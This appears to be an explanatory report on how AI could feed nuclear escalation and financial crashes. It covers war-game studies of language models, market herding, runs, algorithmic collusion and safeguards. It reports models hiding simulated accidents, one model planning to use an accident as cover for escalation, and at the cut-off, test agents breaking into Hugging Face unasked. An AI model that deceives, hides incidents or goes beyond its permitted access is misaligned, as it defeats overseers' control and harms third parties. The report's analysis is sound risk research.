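Singer seems to expect more protection from a confident leader than Slovic and Lin do. Singer says that leaders would not blindly follow an AI's advice against their own judgement. In Slovic and Lin's account, the danger doesn't require blind obedience, because the AI would already have influenced what leaders knew and which options they considered. A president could feel entirely independent and still be choosing from a bad set of options. One can therefore accept Singer's prediction about launch authority and still worry about every earlier step leading to that decision.

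### Safeguards and their gaps

The best-known safeguard is the understanding Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the US, section 1638 of the defence act for 2025 calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. The US had already made a similar commitment in its 2022 defence strategy.

These measures are useful but limited. They make it harder for a future government to automate launch quietly, and they are worth keeping even if, as Singer believes, leaders never wanted to do so. But the Biden-Xi statement involves only two of the nine countries with nuclear weapons, and it gives neither side a way to inspect the other's software. Singer also accepts that governments could change or ignore the laws. In their ChinaTalk discussion, Vaddi and Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, treat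 the US-China agreement as only a starting point.

The larger gap is that a rule about the final decision barely covers the information behind it. Humans had authority over nuclear weapons during all three Cold War alarms, so such a rule would have changed nothing. The alarms ended safely because people had independent evidence and enough time to use it. Dumbacher therefore wants humans to keep control of early warning as well, at least until engineers can prevent AI systems from inventing facts.

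Nuclear fail-safe reviews could cover more of the chain. These are independent, periodic examinations of how well a country's nuclear systems guard against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use. Williams wants every nuclear state to carry out new reviews that account for AI. Earlier reviews could often assume that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement is central, and that tests can show whether a technology works. She thinks AI may undermine all three assumptions.

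Such a review could check what mattered in the false alarms. Reviewers could trace whether two apparently separate warnings depend on the same data or model, and run exercises in which the AI is confidently wrong to see whether operators notice. They could also time how long it takes to get back to the raw readings. One obstacle is that few people could do this well. Williams says developers of advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators and policymakers don't understand advanced AI.

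Singer would put more effort into addressing the weapons that reduce decision time. In the AI Frontiers article, he calls for limits on hypersonic delivery systems, stronger defences and better education about AI for political and military leaders, and he dismisses "purely symbolic measures" to keep AI away from nuclear weapons. Fail-safe reviews can complement these proposals, because decision-makers need both an independent sensor to check a warning against and enough time to consult it.

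By late 2026, military use of AI was moving faster than these safeguards. In January, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy to speed up adoption and remove bureaucratic barriers. Jon Wolfsthal, of the Federation of American Scientists, says that as far as his organization can tell, the Pentagon has no standing guidance on whether or how to integrate AI into NC3. A senior official told Politico that the administration supports human control over nuclear weapons, but this leaves open how much AI may contribute to a warning. Williams wrote in September that the safety and security frameworks for managing AI in nuclear systems did not yet exist. Kimball writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that AI is arriving as the US, Russia and China seek to upgrade their nuclear arsenals.

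## What language models do in simulated nuclear crises

To study how language models might advise officials in a nuclear crisis, researchers have had the models play the leaders of rival states. The best-known result, that models turned to nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises, comes from a study of 21 games by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. Press accounts disagree about what the 95% refers to.

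### The first experiments

In an earlier study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes their method, in which eight simulated countries interacted over 14 days, starting from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. The countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to starting a conflict. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. GPT-4-Base, the only model its developers had not trained with human feedback, escalated most.

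However, the models chose peaceful actions more often than escalatory ones and rarely used nuclear weapons, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a war game about a US-China crisis. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the study as finding that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that their responses shifted when the scenario changed. The game had no nuclear options, so it doesn't show whether models are more likely than people to use nuclear weapons.

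### Payne's tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models play a longer game that included nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two invented countries loosely based on the US and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played once against itself. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

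The models chose from a ladder of 30 actions. Eight were concessions, ranging from a symbolic one to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to their pre-crisis positions. Eleven applied diplomatic, economic or conventional military pressure. The top ten were nuclear, ranging from announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration to attacking the enemy's capital and population centres. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the numbers Payne used to rank them.

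Nine games had no deadline other than a 40-turn maximum. The other 12 had deadlines of 12, 15 or 20 turns, and whichever model controlled more territory at the deadline won. The wins in this table exclude games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games reaching limited nuclear use or higher | Games reaching a threat to cities or higher | Games reaching all-out nuclear war |
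|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Claude usually did what it had announced when little was at stake, but often went further than it had announced once the crisis turned nuclear. Gemini was unpredictable throughout. GPT-5.2 changed most between games without a deadline and games with one, reaching limited nuclear use in one of the six without and all eight with. On the last turn of a contest over minerals, it wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", then ordered a tactical strike and won.

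This is good evidence that a model can look restrained in one test and not in another. It is weaker evidence that the deadline caused the change, because the games with deadlines also had more alarming stories. In one, the models were told that success required "decisive nuclear action" before the enemy could attack. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

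No model ever chose any of the eight options for yielding. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and attacks.

The rules favoured escalation. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. A threat to destroy cities counted for much less until one side had used a nuclear weapon, which gave both sides more reason to use one. Nuclear combat wore down both sides' forces, but the score had no separate penalty for civilian deaths. Payne doesn't say that he explained these formulas to the models, but they could see how their position changed each turn.

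### What the 95% figure counts

Payne's paper contains two different 95% figures, each amounting to 20 of 21 games. One is the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, such as putting weapons on alert or making threats. The other is the share with at least some tactical nuclear use.

The press release, King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gives the first figure in its headline and the second in a quotation from Payne. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* opens by reporting nuclear strikes in 95% of scenarios, then gives the same percentage for signalling. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* puts tactical use at about 75%, which is close to the average of the three models' rates. That average is below 95%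 because a game counts towards the 95% if either side uses tactical nuclear weapons.

The figure for nuclear use may also be slightly too high. Payne counted every action ranked at or above a limited nuclear strike, and two of the higher-ranked actions are threats to attack cities. Three times, a country made such a threat when nobody had yet used a nuclear weapon. If no strike followed, the game would count as nuclear use even though no nuclear weapon was used.

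Counting by game also makes a fairly rare move look routine. The two sides made 658 moves across all the games, and a game counted toward the 95% if it included even one nuclear strike. If each move had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, 45% of 15-turn games between two players would include at least one.

### Who started the all-out wars

Payne included accidents to represent technical failures, miscommunication and unauthorized action. When a model chose a nuclear action, the simulation sometimes replaced it with one that was one to three steps higher on the escalation ladder. The chance was 5%, 10% or 15%, depending on how the model had rated the risk of miscalculation. Only the side that made the move learned that it was an accident.

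Critics object that this rule produced more all-out nuclear wars than the models' own choices did. Payne's results support them. The tournament recorded three moves to all-out war, all in games between GPT-5.2 and Gemini with a deadline:

| Model | Scenario | What the model chose | What the simulation did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Fear of a first strike | All-out nuclear war | Carried out the choice |
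| GPT-5.2 | Fear of a first strike | A final warning before a strategic strike | Raised it to all-out nuclear war |
| GPT-5.2 | Threat to the regime's survival | Several tactical nuclear strikes | Raised it to all-out nuclear war |

The 14% for GPT-5.2 in the earlier table comes entirely from two accidents. Both happened on the final turn, so the model had no chance to explain the mistake or pull back. Payne says in his main text that they were accidents, but in several footnotes he writes that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war, and in one passage he describes it as willing to go that far.

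Subtracting the two accidental wars doesn't show what would have happened without the rule. Accidents occurred on 46 turns, across 18 of the 21 games, and an earlier accident could have provoked an opponent into a move that it then chose freely. Without accidents, Gemini might have been less likely to launch, or it might have launched anyway.

The rule also makes the comparison between models partly a matter of luck. Claude never chose anything above a threat to destroy cities, but that threat was its highest move in most of its games, according to the table. An accidental jump of two or three steps from that threat would have meant all-out war. If the three sizes of jump were equally likely, a model that made the threat ten times would have had a 29% to 65% chance of starting at least one all-out war by accident. Claude's count of zero all-out wars therefore reflects its choices, but doesn't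 show that its strategy was safe.

Whether GPT-5.2's two wars were accidental depends on which decision we ask about. It didn't choose to destroy cities in either game, but in both it took a dangerous step to try to win, and an accident escalated it. In the first game, it chose to make a threat, and the accident turned the threat into an attack. In the second, it had already started a nuclear war with strikes it called "strictly limited to military targets", and the accident made that war much larger. These cases differ from the Soviet false alarm of 1983, when nobody had decided to threaten or attack anyone.

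To an opponent, a launch that Gemini chose would look the same as one that the simulation forced on GPT-5.2. No model told its opponent about an accident, although the simulation prompted models to consider doing so. One model planned to use its accident as cover for a deliberate escalation.

Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. Payne compares this with the human tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character rather than their circumstances. But assuming intent was also a reasonable guess in a game where players could lie about their intentions and Claude often went further than it had signalled. The models had nothing comparable to the other sensor that officers could check before dismissing the Cold War alarms.

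Readers of the study could make a similar mistake. The accidents in 86% of games happened because the simulation overrode the models' choices, but Jacobs took them to mean that the models had chosen actions beyond what their own reasoning supported.

### What later experiments changed

A war game in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) suggests that the goal given to a model strongly affects whether a crisis ends in nuclear strikes. Two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, faced a crisis over a disputed border. When the models set their own agendas, they avoided war, although they did carry out nuclear demonstrations. When Red was given extra tactical nuclear weapons, the two sides still found a way out of the crisis. The game ended in nuclear strikes only when Red had an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its own terms.

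Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie had proposed that models escalate because they learn from writing that has far more about coercion and deterrence than about backing down. League and Dawson suspect that the game's objective causes the escalation instead. However, they ran only a few games of each kind and let the models write their own moves rather than pick from a menu. They say they can't tell which difference from Payne's design mattered. Both explanations could be partly true, since a goal may bring out a habit that the model learned in training.

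Jensen and colleagues asked eight models for advice on 151 nuclear-policy scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, instead of running a long game. This allowed many more repetitions, and they collected about 380,000 answers. Their study named real countries, whereas earlier nuclear studies had used invented ones.

In the escalation scenarios, 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Most of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but was also the most likely to recommend no escalation. These percentages describe individual answers, so they don't contradict Payne's figures for whole games, in which two players had many chances to threaten or use nuclear weapons.

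Models often changed their answers when the same escalation question was repeated with its options in a different order. Across five orderings, they gave the same answer every time for only 43% of questions. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), the company's summary of a benchmark it worked on, reports a range from 25% for the least consistent model to 72% for the most consistent. A leader consulting one of these models could therefore get different advice by asking again with the options reordered.

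Models also recommended a nuclear option more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when advising the US (10%). Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and the possibility of a nuclear strike changed the rate by at most about eight percentage points. The gap between the two countries could mean that the models are biased against North Korea, or that they recognize real differences between the countries' positions. The benchmark has no correct answers, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

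Jensen and colleagues report that in Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), some models recommended a strike far less often when prompted to reason in Japanese instead of English.

### From a simulated war to a real one

These experiments can reveal tendencies in a model's advice and what changes them, which is useful to anyone deciding whether to use a model to advise a crisis staff. For example, a test that finds GPT-5.2 restrained should be repeated with a deadline. Tests should also check whether the model ever suggests a concession when one would be sensible.

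These studies can't provide the chance of a nuclear war, because that would depend on how often real crises occur, whether leaders ask a model for advice and whether they follow it, and none of the studies measures these. Payne's percentages also come from 21 games with rules and stories that he chose. Another designer could get a much lower rate by changing the goal, as League and Dawson did. A critic adds in *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?* that Payne had no human players in the same scenarios. People might also have escalated under those rules, so the study alone can't show that the models were more willing than humans to use nuclear weapons.

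Choosing a nuclear strike in a game doesn't show that a model wants to harm people. Payne asked the models to play national leaders in a contest that they could win by escalating, so they were playing a role, like the actor who plays a gangster in Summerfield and colleagues' example. GPT-5.2's efforts to spare cities also don't prove that it cared about the people in them.

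## How AI could cause or deepen a financial crash

A financial crash is a sudden, steep fall in the prices of shares or other assets. It often comes with a run, in which investors or depositors rush to take their money out of a fund or bank before it fails. AI could contribute to either even if each system did what its owner asked, because the harm could come from many systems acting at once. Most of these cases are therefore structural risks.

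In markets, unlike in nuclear command, machines already carry out the final step. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, put algorithmic trading based on machine learning at 60–70% of share trading by volume in the US and other major markets. That figure doesn't measure how much discretion the algorithms have.

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, a UK regulator, surveyed financial firms about their use of AI in 2024. Of the firms' uses of AI, 55% involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Firms have probably granted AI more autonomy since then. The figures also cover every use, from fraud checks to marketing, so a few trading desks could be giving AI much more autonomy than is typical.

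### When similar models make the same trade

Herding occurs when many market participants make the same trade at the same time. Every seller needs a buyer, so if most traders want to sell a share, its price has to fall until someone is willing to buy. People usually disagree about what a piece of news means, which limits herding.

AI could remove some of that disagreement. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned in June 2026 that autonomous agents could cause a "market meltdown" if they all responded to a signal in the same way. She was more concerned about newer systems that pursue goals with little supervision than about the algorithms markets have used for years, and said the newer systems might need new rules (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*).

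Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, made a similar argument in Milan that November. According to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), he was worried about traders using a small group of models trained on overlapping data. He had already warned of herding in February 2025, as quoted in Treasury & Risk's *AI's Speed Presents Risks to Financial Markets* (2025). The Milan address, *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications* (2026), was his fourth on AI in a year.

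Research at the Federal Reserve suggests that AI might instead reduce herding in markets. In 2025 Anne Hansen and Seung Jung Lee had language models repeat a classic experiment on herding. Traders take turns to buy or sell an asset, and each has a private clue to its value and can see what earlier traders did. A trader herds if they buy because others bought, even though their own clue suggests that the asset is worth less. The models relied mainly on their own clues and herded less than people had. But when Hansen and Lee explicitly told them to maximize profit, they followed others where that was the best strategy.

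These results conflict with the central bankers' warnings less than they seem to. Hansen and Lee tested whether traders copy each other when they have separate clues. Breeden and Barr worry about traders who use the same model to read the same news. Those traders would sell together even if none of them copied the others.

Investors who use the same AI model may make similar choices even if they give it different instructions. Quantpedia's *Do LLM “Crowds” Produce Investment Signals?* describes a test in which a language model played many invented investors, whose choices were combined into a portfolio of US shares. This portfolio shared 92% of its holdings with one from a single neutral prompt, and 25 of the invented investors were enough to reproduce about 88% of it. It leaned towards the companies that get the most media attention. Choosing shares in normal conditions is different from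 selling in a panic, but the test suggests that a thousand customers with personalized AI advisers could end up owning nearly the same shares.

### How forced sales feed on themselves

Once prices start to fall, investors who bought assets partly with borrowed money may have to sell even if they want to hold on. Leverage is the ratio of an investor's assets to its own capital, or equity.

Suppose ten funds each hold assets worth 100, financed by 20 of equity and 80 of debt, and each has a rule to keep its leverage at the current level of five. The price of the assets falls by 2%. Each fund's assets are now worth 98 and its equity is 18, so its leverage has risen to about 5.4. With equity of 18, it can hold only 90 of assets, so it has to sell 8.

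The funds sell 80 in total. If every 40 sold lowers the price by 1%, the price falls another 2%, as much as in the original shock, and the new losses force the funds to sell again. If only three funds follow the rule, they sell 24 and the price falls another 0.6%.

More generally, if *n* funds each hold assets *A* at leverage *L*, a price fall of *p* per cent leads to

next fall (%) = n × (L − 1) × A × p / 4,000.

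*A* shrinks with every sale, so the falls eventually die out. The table shows how far the price has fallen by then.

| Case | First fall | Second fall | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten funds, leverage of five | 2% | 2% | 9.8% |
| Three funds, leverage of five | 2% | 0.6% | 2.8% |
| Ten funds, leverage of three | 2% | 1% | 3.8% |

The numbers are invented, and they leave out the bargain hunters who would normally start buying as the price fell. The rule also doesn't require AI, since a spreadsheet could apply it. AI would matter if it moved a market from the second row to the first, by leading more funds to adopt the same risk model or to act on it at the same moment. It could also leave bargain hunters less time to buy.

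Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) name malicious use, misinformation and misalignment among the ways AI could undermine financial stability. In later work, they used a formal model and found that speed and shared data can both make the change from calm to crisis more abrupt.

The third row shows that similar models are only part of the problem. Reducing leverage from five to three limits the damage almost as much as taking seven of the ten funds out of the spiral, and regulators know much more about how to reduce leverage.

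### The Flash Crash and Knight Capital

Automated trading has gone badly wrong even without modern AI. The best-known case is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, which two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, investigated together.

That afternoon, with investors already nervous about Greek government debt, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then traded them back and forth among themselves. This raised the volume, so the fund company's program sold faster, even though few buyers were holding on to the contracts. In one 14-second stretch, the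 high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped the fall in futures by pausing trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover when trading resumed. Individual shares kept falling for longer because many firms' systems had stopped trading when prices moved so quickly. With hardly any serious offers left, some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. Most prices had returned close to their earlier levels by 3 pm, and the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

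There may also have been some misuse. US prosecutors later charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating the market that day by placing large orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty, but how much he contributed to the crash is disputed.

On 1 August 2012, an installation error at Knight Capital, a large US broker, cost the firm more than $460 million. A technician installing new trading software had missed one of eight servers. The new software reused an old setting, which still activated an abandoned function on that server. When the market opened, the server kept sending orders without registering that they had already been filled. Within about 45 minutes, Knight had made 4 million trades in 154 stocks and held billions of dollars' worth of positions it didn't want.

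No automatic safeguard caught the problem. According to the SEC, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails referring to the error before trading began, but nobody acted on them. After trading began, engineers removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old function there too. The orders stopped when Knight disabled the system. The firm survived only through an emergency investment of about $400 million, and later merged with a rival.

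Both events were accidents in which the programs had no goals beyond their assigned tasks, and neither came close to a global catastrophe. In 2010 nobody had to find a faulty program, because a five-second pause in trading was enough for buyers to return, but the same pause would have barely helped Knight.

### Runs that take minutes

A bank lends out most of the money it takes in, so it can't repay every depositor at once. Depositors who expect others to withdraw their money therefore have a reason to withdraw first. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its customers, using phones and group chats, withdrew $42 billion in a day and were trying to withdraw another $100 billion the next morning.

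AI agents could make bank runs even faster. Customers have so far had to order each transfer themselves, but Barr said in Milan that an agent could move their money as soon as it detected a better interest rate or a sign of instability. Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026) reports his warning that if many customers used similar agents, a run could unfold within minutes, before banks could raise cash or regulators step in.

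Barr also said that large banks already encounter AI assistants trying to act in customers' accounts, and can't check whether the assistants are genuine or whether the customer agreed. He didn't name the banks or say how many incidents there had been. Better identity checks would help with impostors, but CNA reports that his warning about runs covered legitimate agents too. Deposit insurance might help more, since an agent acting for a fully insured customer has little reason to pull money out of a failing bank, though it could still move the money for a better interest rate.

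Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank (ECB) working paper, tested how AI investors behave when a run is possible. The paper gives its authors' views and not the ECB's. In their simulation, 50 investors own a mutual fund, and 30 of them are AI agents that have to choose at the same time whether to leave or stay. Leaving pays 1 for certain. The fund has to sell 1.25 worth of assets for every 1 it pays out, so each departure hurts those who remain. If *W* others leave, staying pays

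2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W),

where θ measures the strength of the fund's investments on a scale from 0 to 1. At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody else leaves, but only about 0.79 if the other 29 agents do. It therefore makes sense to stay if the others will stay and to leave if they will leave. When θ is below 0.5, leaving is always better. Above about 0.77, staying is.

Anand and colleagues compared two types of agent. Q-learning agents learn by trial and error. They keep a running score for each action and update it with

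new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × latest payoff.

These agents played 500,000 rounds, experimenting less as they went on, and the researchers repeated the training 25 times. The other agents were 30 separate calls to a language model, DeepSeek's R1. All received the same description of the game and reasoned about it without practice.

| Version of the game | Q-learning agents | Language-model agents |
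|---|---|---|
| All agents know θ, and the fund cannot default | All leave when θ is below about 0.56 and stay above it | All leave below 0.5 and stay above 0.77, but they split in between |
| The fund may default and pay nothing | Most switch to staying only at around 0.85 | Almost the same as without default |
| Each agent gets a slightly different estimate of θ, with no default | Too many leave when the estimates are imprecise | They leave or stay roughly as theory predicts |

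In the second version, a fund with θ = 0.8 pays 2 four times out of five and nothing otherwise, if everyone stays. Staying is then worth 1.6 on average, while leaving pays a certain 1, so the agents should stay. But each default reduces an agent's score for staying by a tenth, and five in a row bring it from 1.6 to about 0.94, below the payoff from leaving. The chance of five defaults in a row is only about 1 in 3,000, but if all 25 values of θ come up equally often, the agent meets this value about 20,000 times. Once it has begun to leave, it rarely finds out that staying usually pays more. Its departure also lowers the payoff for everyone who stays, which pushes them to leave too.

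This is known as the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove will never sit on a cold one either. Two further tests support that explanation. When the fund paid 0.75 instead of nothing in a default, with the same average return, the switching point dropped by about 20 percentage points. When the agents gave less weight to their latest experience, they drifted towards leaving more slowly.

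Some of this caution looks excessive because the theory assumes investors care only about average returns. A person with savings in a fund that fails one time in five might reasonably withdraw them. But the Q-learning agents were supposed to maximize their payoffs and had no reason to value safety for its own sake, and they ended up with less than they could have had.

The language models' failure is harder to fit with Breeden's warning. Identical copies of one model with identical instructions reached different decisions, because some expected the others to stay and some assumed the worst, so using the same model doesn't guarantee the same trade. Giving each copy a slightly different estimate of θ made their reasoning more alike, but with θ at 0.55, 14 stayed and 16 left, mainly because their estimates differed. Fewer chose to leave when the instructions didn't mention money or funds, so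 wording alone can affect how likely a model is to leave.

The simulation is good evidence that the two kinds of agent can fail differently in the same market, but it can't show how likely either failure is in practice. Each game contained only one kind of agent, the language-model results come from a single model, and real trading firms use more elaborate methods than basic Q-learning.

*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) tested seven leading language models in simulated bank runs, crowdfunding campaigns and debt rollovers, in which lenders decide whether to renew a loan. Coordination failed across the models. Changes to commitments, information or incentives could help, but the same change helped some models much more than others. Getting enough agents to commit before the run became self-reinforcing mattered most. A bank therefore couldn't establish that its customers'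 agents were safe by testing each one alone.

### Algorithms that learn to collude

The Q-learning agents in *Ex Machina* coordinated in a way that left them worse off. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found another kind of coordination, which benefits the algorithms' owners at other traders' expense.

In one simulated market, several Q-learning traders had private information about an asset's value. Heavy trading by any of them moved the price closer to that value and left less profit for all, so the group profited most when each traded lightly. The traders learned to do this and made more than they would have by competing, although nobody told them to collude and they had no way to communicate.

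The algorithms learned to avoid aggressive trading in two ways. When prices were easy to interpret, they learned to punish signs of aggressive trading by rivals with a period of aggressive trading of their own. When random trades made prices harder to interpret, they could reach much the same result through bad learning, because an aggressive trade that happened to lose money got a low score and the algorithm stopped trying it. This resembles the hot stove effect, in which a learner avoids an option after a bad result, except that here the mistake is profitable as long as the other algorithms make it too.

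Barr cited research of this kind in Milan, but its connection to a crash is indirect. Collusion makes prices less informative and markets less competitive, which is mainly a steady cost to other investors. It might deepen a crash if the traders who would normally buy during a sell-off had all learned to trade cautiously, but the experiment doesn't test that. Enforcement is also harder, because laws against collusion generally require an agreement, and these algorithms collude without one.

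### Dependence on a few providers

Competing firms may rent their models, computing power and data from the same companies. In the 2024 UK survey, the three most commonly named providers made up 73% of those listed for cloud computing and 44% for AI models. In November 2026, Boris Vujčić, vice-president of the ECB, named the concentration of technology providers as a risk, according to EconoTimes.

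If a shared provider breaks down, many firms can lose their risk or fraud systems at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some at banks. A similar failure during a sell-off could be much more expensive, since a firm that can't measure its risk may stop buying. A bad update to a popular model could be harder to notice than a breakdown, because the model would appear to work while giving every customer the same wrong answer.

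American Banker's *5 dystopian AI futures bankers heard about at Jackson Hole* reports the economist Markus Brunnermeier's concern, raised at the Federal Reserve's Jackson Hole meeting, that AI providers could shape or manipulate financial products in ways outsiders can't see. He also pointed out that a model's error, or a malicious instruction hidden in what it reads, could cause an unauthorized trade. Agents could also attack financial firms. PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability* reports that the head of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally, has warned of autonomous systems exploiting cyber weaknesses.

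One response is to have several AI models check a trade and to go ahead if enough of them agree. The appeal, as Brunnermeier described it, is that no human has to follow the reasoning. But agreement is only reassuring if the models could have made different mistakes. Two missile warnings based on the same faulty data don't confirm each other, and three models from one provider might be little more reliable than one.

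### Circuit breakers and kill switches

A circuit breaker pauses trading when prices have moved too far. US stock markets stop for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, stop for another 15 minutes at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. After the Flash Crash, regulators added pauses for individual shares. Anand and colleagues recommend such safeguards partly because they work even when no one knows what sort of AI is behind the selling.

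In the example with ten funds at a leverage of five, the price would be down about 7.1% after the fourth fall, just enough to trigger the first pause, which lasts 15 minutes. During the pause, outside buyers could look at the price and lenders could offer the funds more time. The pause wouldn't reduce the funds' debts, so if nobody helped, the selling would resume where it had stopped.

Circuit breakers can also make selling worse, because traders who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it. In January 2016 China introduced a system that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. The system closed the market on two of its first four trading days, the second time after less than half an hour of trading, and the authorities suspended it. Those limits were unusually close together, but a learning algorithm might well find on its own that selling just before a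 halt is profitable.

A trading pause helps most when it brings in new information or new buyers. Human traders can use 15 minutes to find out that a rumour is false, but AI agents that share a model and a news feed could simply reach the same conclusion again. Bank deposits have no equivalent safeguard, because a bank that suspends withdrawals for 15 minutes may frighten customers who had not been planning to withdraw their money.

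A kill switch stops one firm's system by cancelling its outstanding orders and blocking new ones. US exchanges and brokers proposed such switches after Knight's failure, and EU rules already require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders at once. Extending this requirement to AI agents would be sensible. Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average, so a switch triggered after five minutes might have kept the loss nearer $50 million. Knight would still have had to sell the shares it had already bought.

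Kill switches work best when a single system is clearly faulty. They are much less useful against herding, because each firm's system may be responding sensibly to the information it has, and no firm has a reason to switch its own off first. If many firms switched theirs off at once, they could recreate the worst part of the Flash Crash, when automated systems stopped trading and left almost no buyers. So a market may need a way to decide which systems should keep running, as well as a way to stop them.

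Barr called for agents with access to bank accounts to be subject to strict authentication, explicit proof of consent for each action and technical limits on what they can do. Requiring consent for every transfer would bring back the human delay that slowed past runs, but it would also remove much of the reason for having an agent. A daily limit on how much an agent can move seems a better compromise, because it would slow a run without requiring the bank to work out whether a withdrawal was driven by panic or by a better interest rate elsewhere.

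Regulators would also need to know which systems firms are using. Anand and colleagues want firms to disclose the types of AI they deploy and how they trained them, since stress tests would otherwise miss the differences that mattered in the simulation. Disclosure would also help regulators assess herding, because nobody outside the firms can currently tell whether ten funds are using different risk models or the same one.

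### Losses from an AI investment bust

AI could also be involved in a crash because investors have paid too much for AI companies, without any AI system making a decision. Adrian (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*, treats the rapid rise in AI companies' valuations separately from the way AI is changing the business of finance.

The Federal Reserve reported in November 2026 that 87% of the market contacts it surveyed saw AI as a risk to financial stability, up from 50% in the spring. Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026) gives the number of respondents as 23, so the 87% is 20 people. They mentioned cyberattacks, complicated financing and the chance that disappointing AI profits would pull down the whole market, according to Schroeder's *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* (2026). The figure is therefore a poor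 measure of how many people fear AI trading.

Investment in AI is itself a large financial risk. Schroeder reports that companies had issued $680 billion of debt related to advanced computing by October 2026, five times as much as in all of 2023. Barr expected the seven largest AI companies to have more than $800 billion of debt on their balance sheets by the end of the year, and estimated their other commitments, such as data-centre leases and guarantees, at over $3 trillion. Some of the financing is circular, because chip makers and cloud companies invest in AI firms that use the money to buy their chips and computing power. If those firms can't find enough paying customers, the investors lose both their investment and the sales.

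Barr said he was concerned that falling prices could force hedge funds and other heavily indebted investors to sell. The Fed found that hedge funds' leverage was still at its highest since records began in 2013, the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞 reports in *聯儲局調查:87%受訪者列AI為突出金融穩定風險*. Barr said he was less worried about direct losses, because the debt behind the boom was still limited.

The two risks could combine in the ten-fund example. Disappointing profits at an AI company could cause the first 2% fall, and similar trading models could help turn it into 9.8%. Better trading safeguards would reduce only the further fall. If AI companies turned out to be worth much less than investors had paid, their shares would still have to fall, even if trading stayed orderly.

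## Cases that are accidents to the developer and purposeful in the system

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had asked them to, but the agents pursued the break-in for days, divided up the work and discussed whether it was allowed. That makes the case harder to label than the Flash Crash or the Soviet false alarm of 1983, in which no machine had an aim beyond its assigned task.

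### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into software through a specified weakness. To pass, an agent has to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and intended each agent to work alone without internet access.

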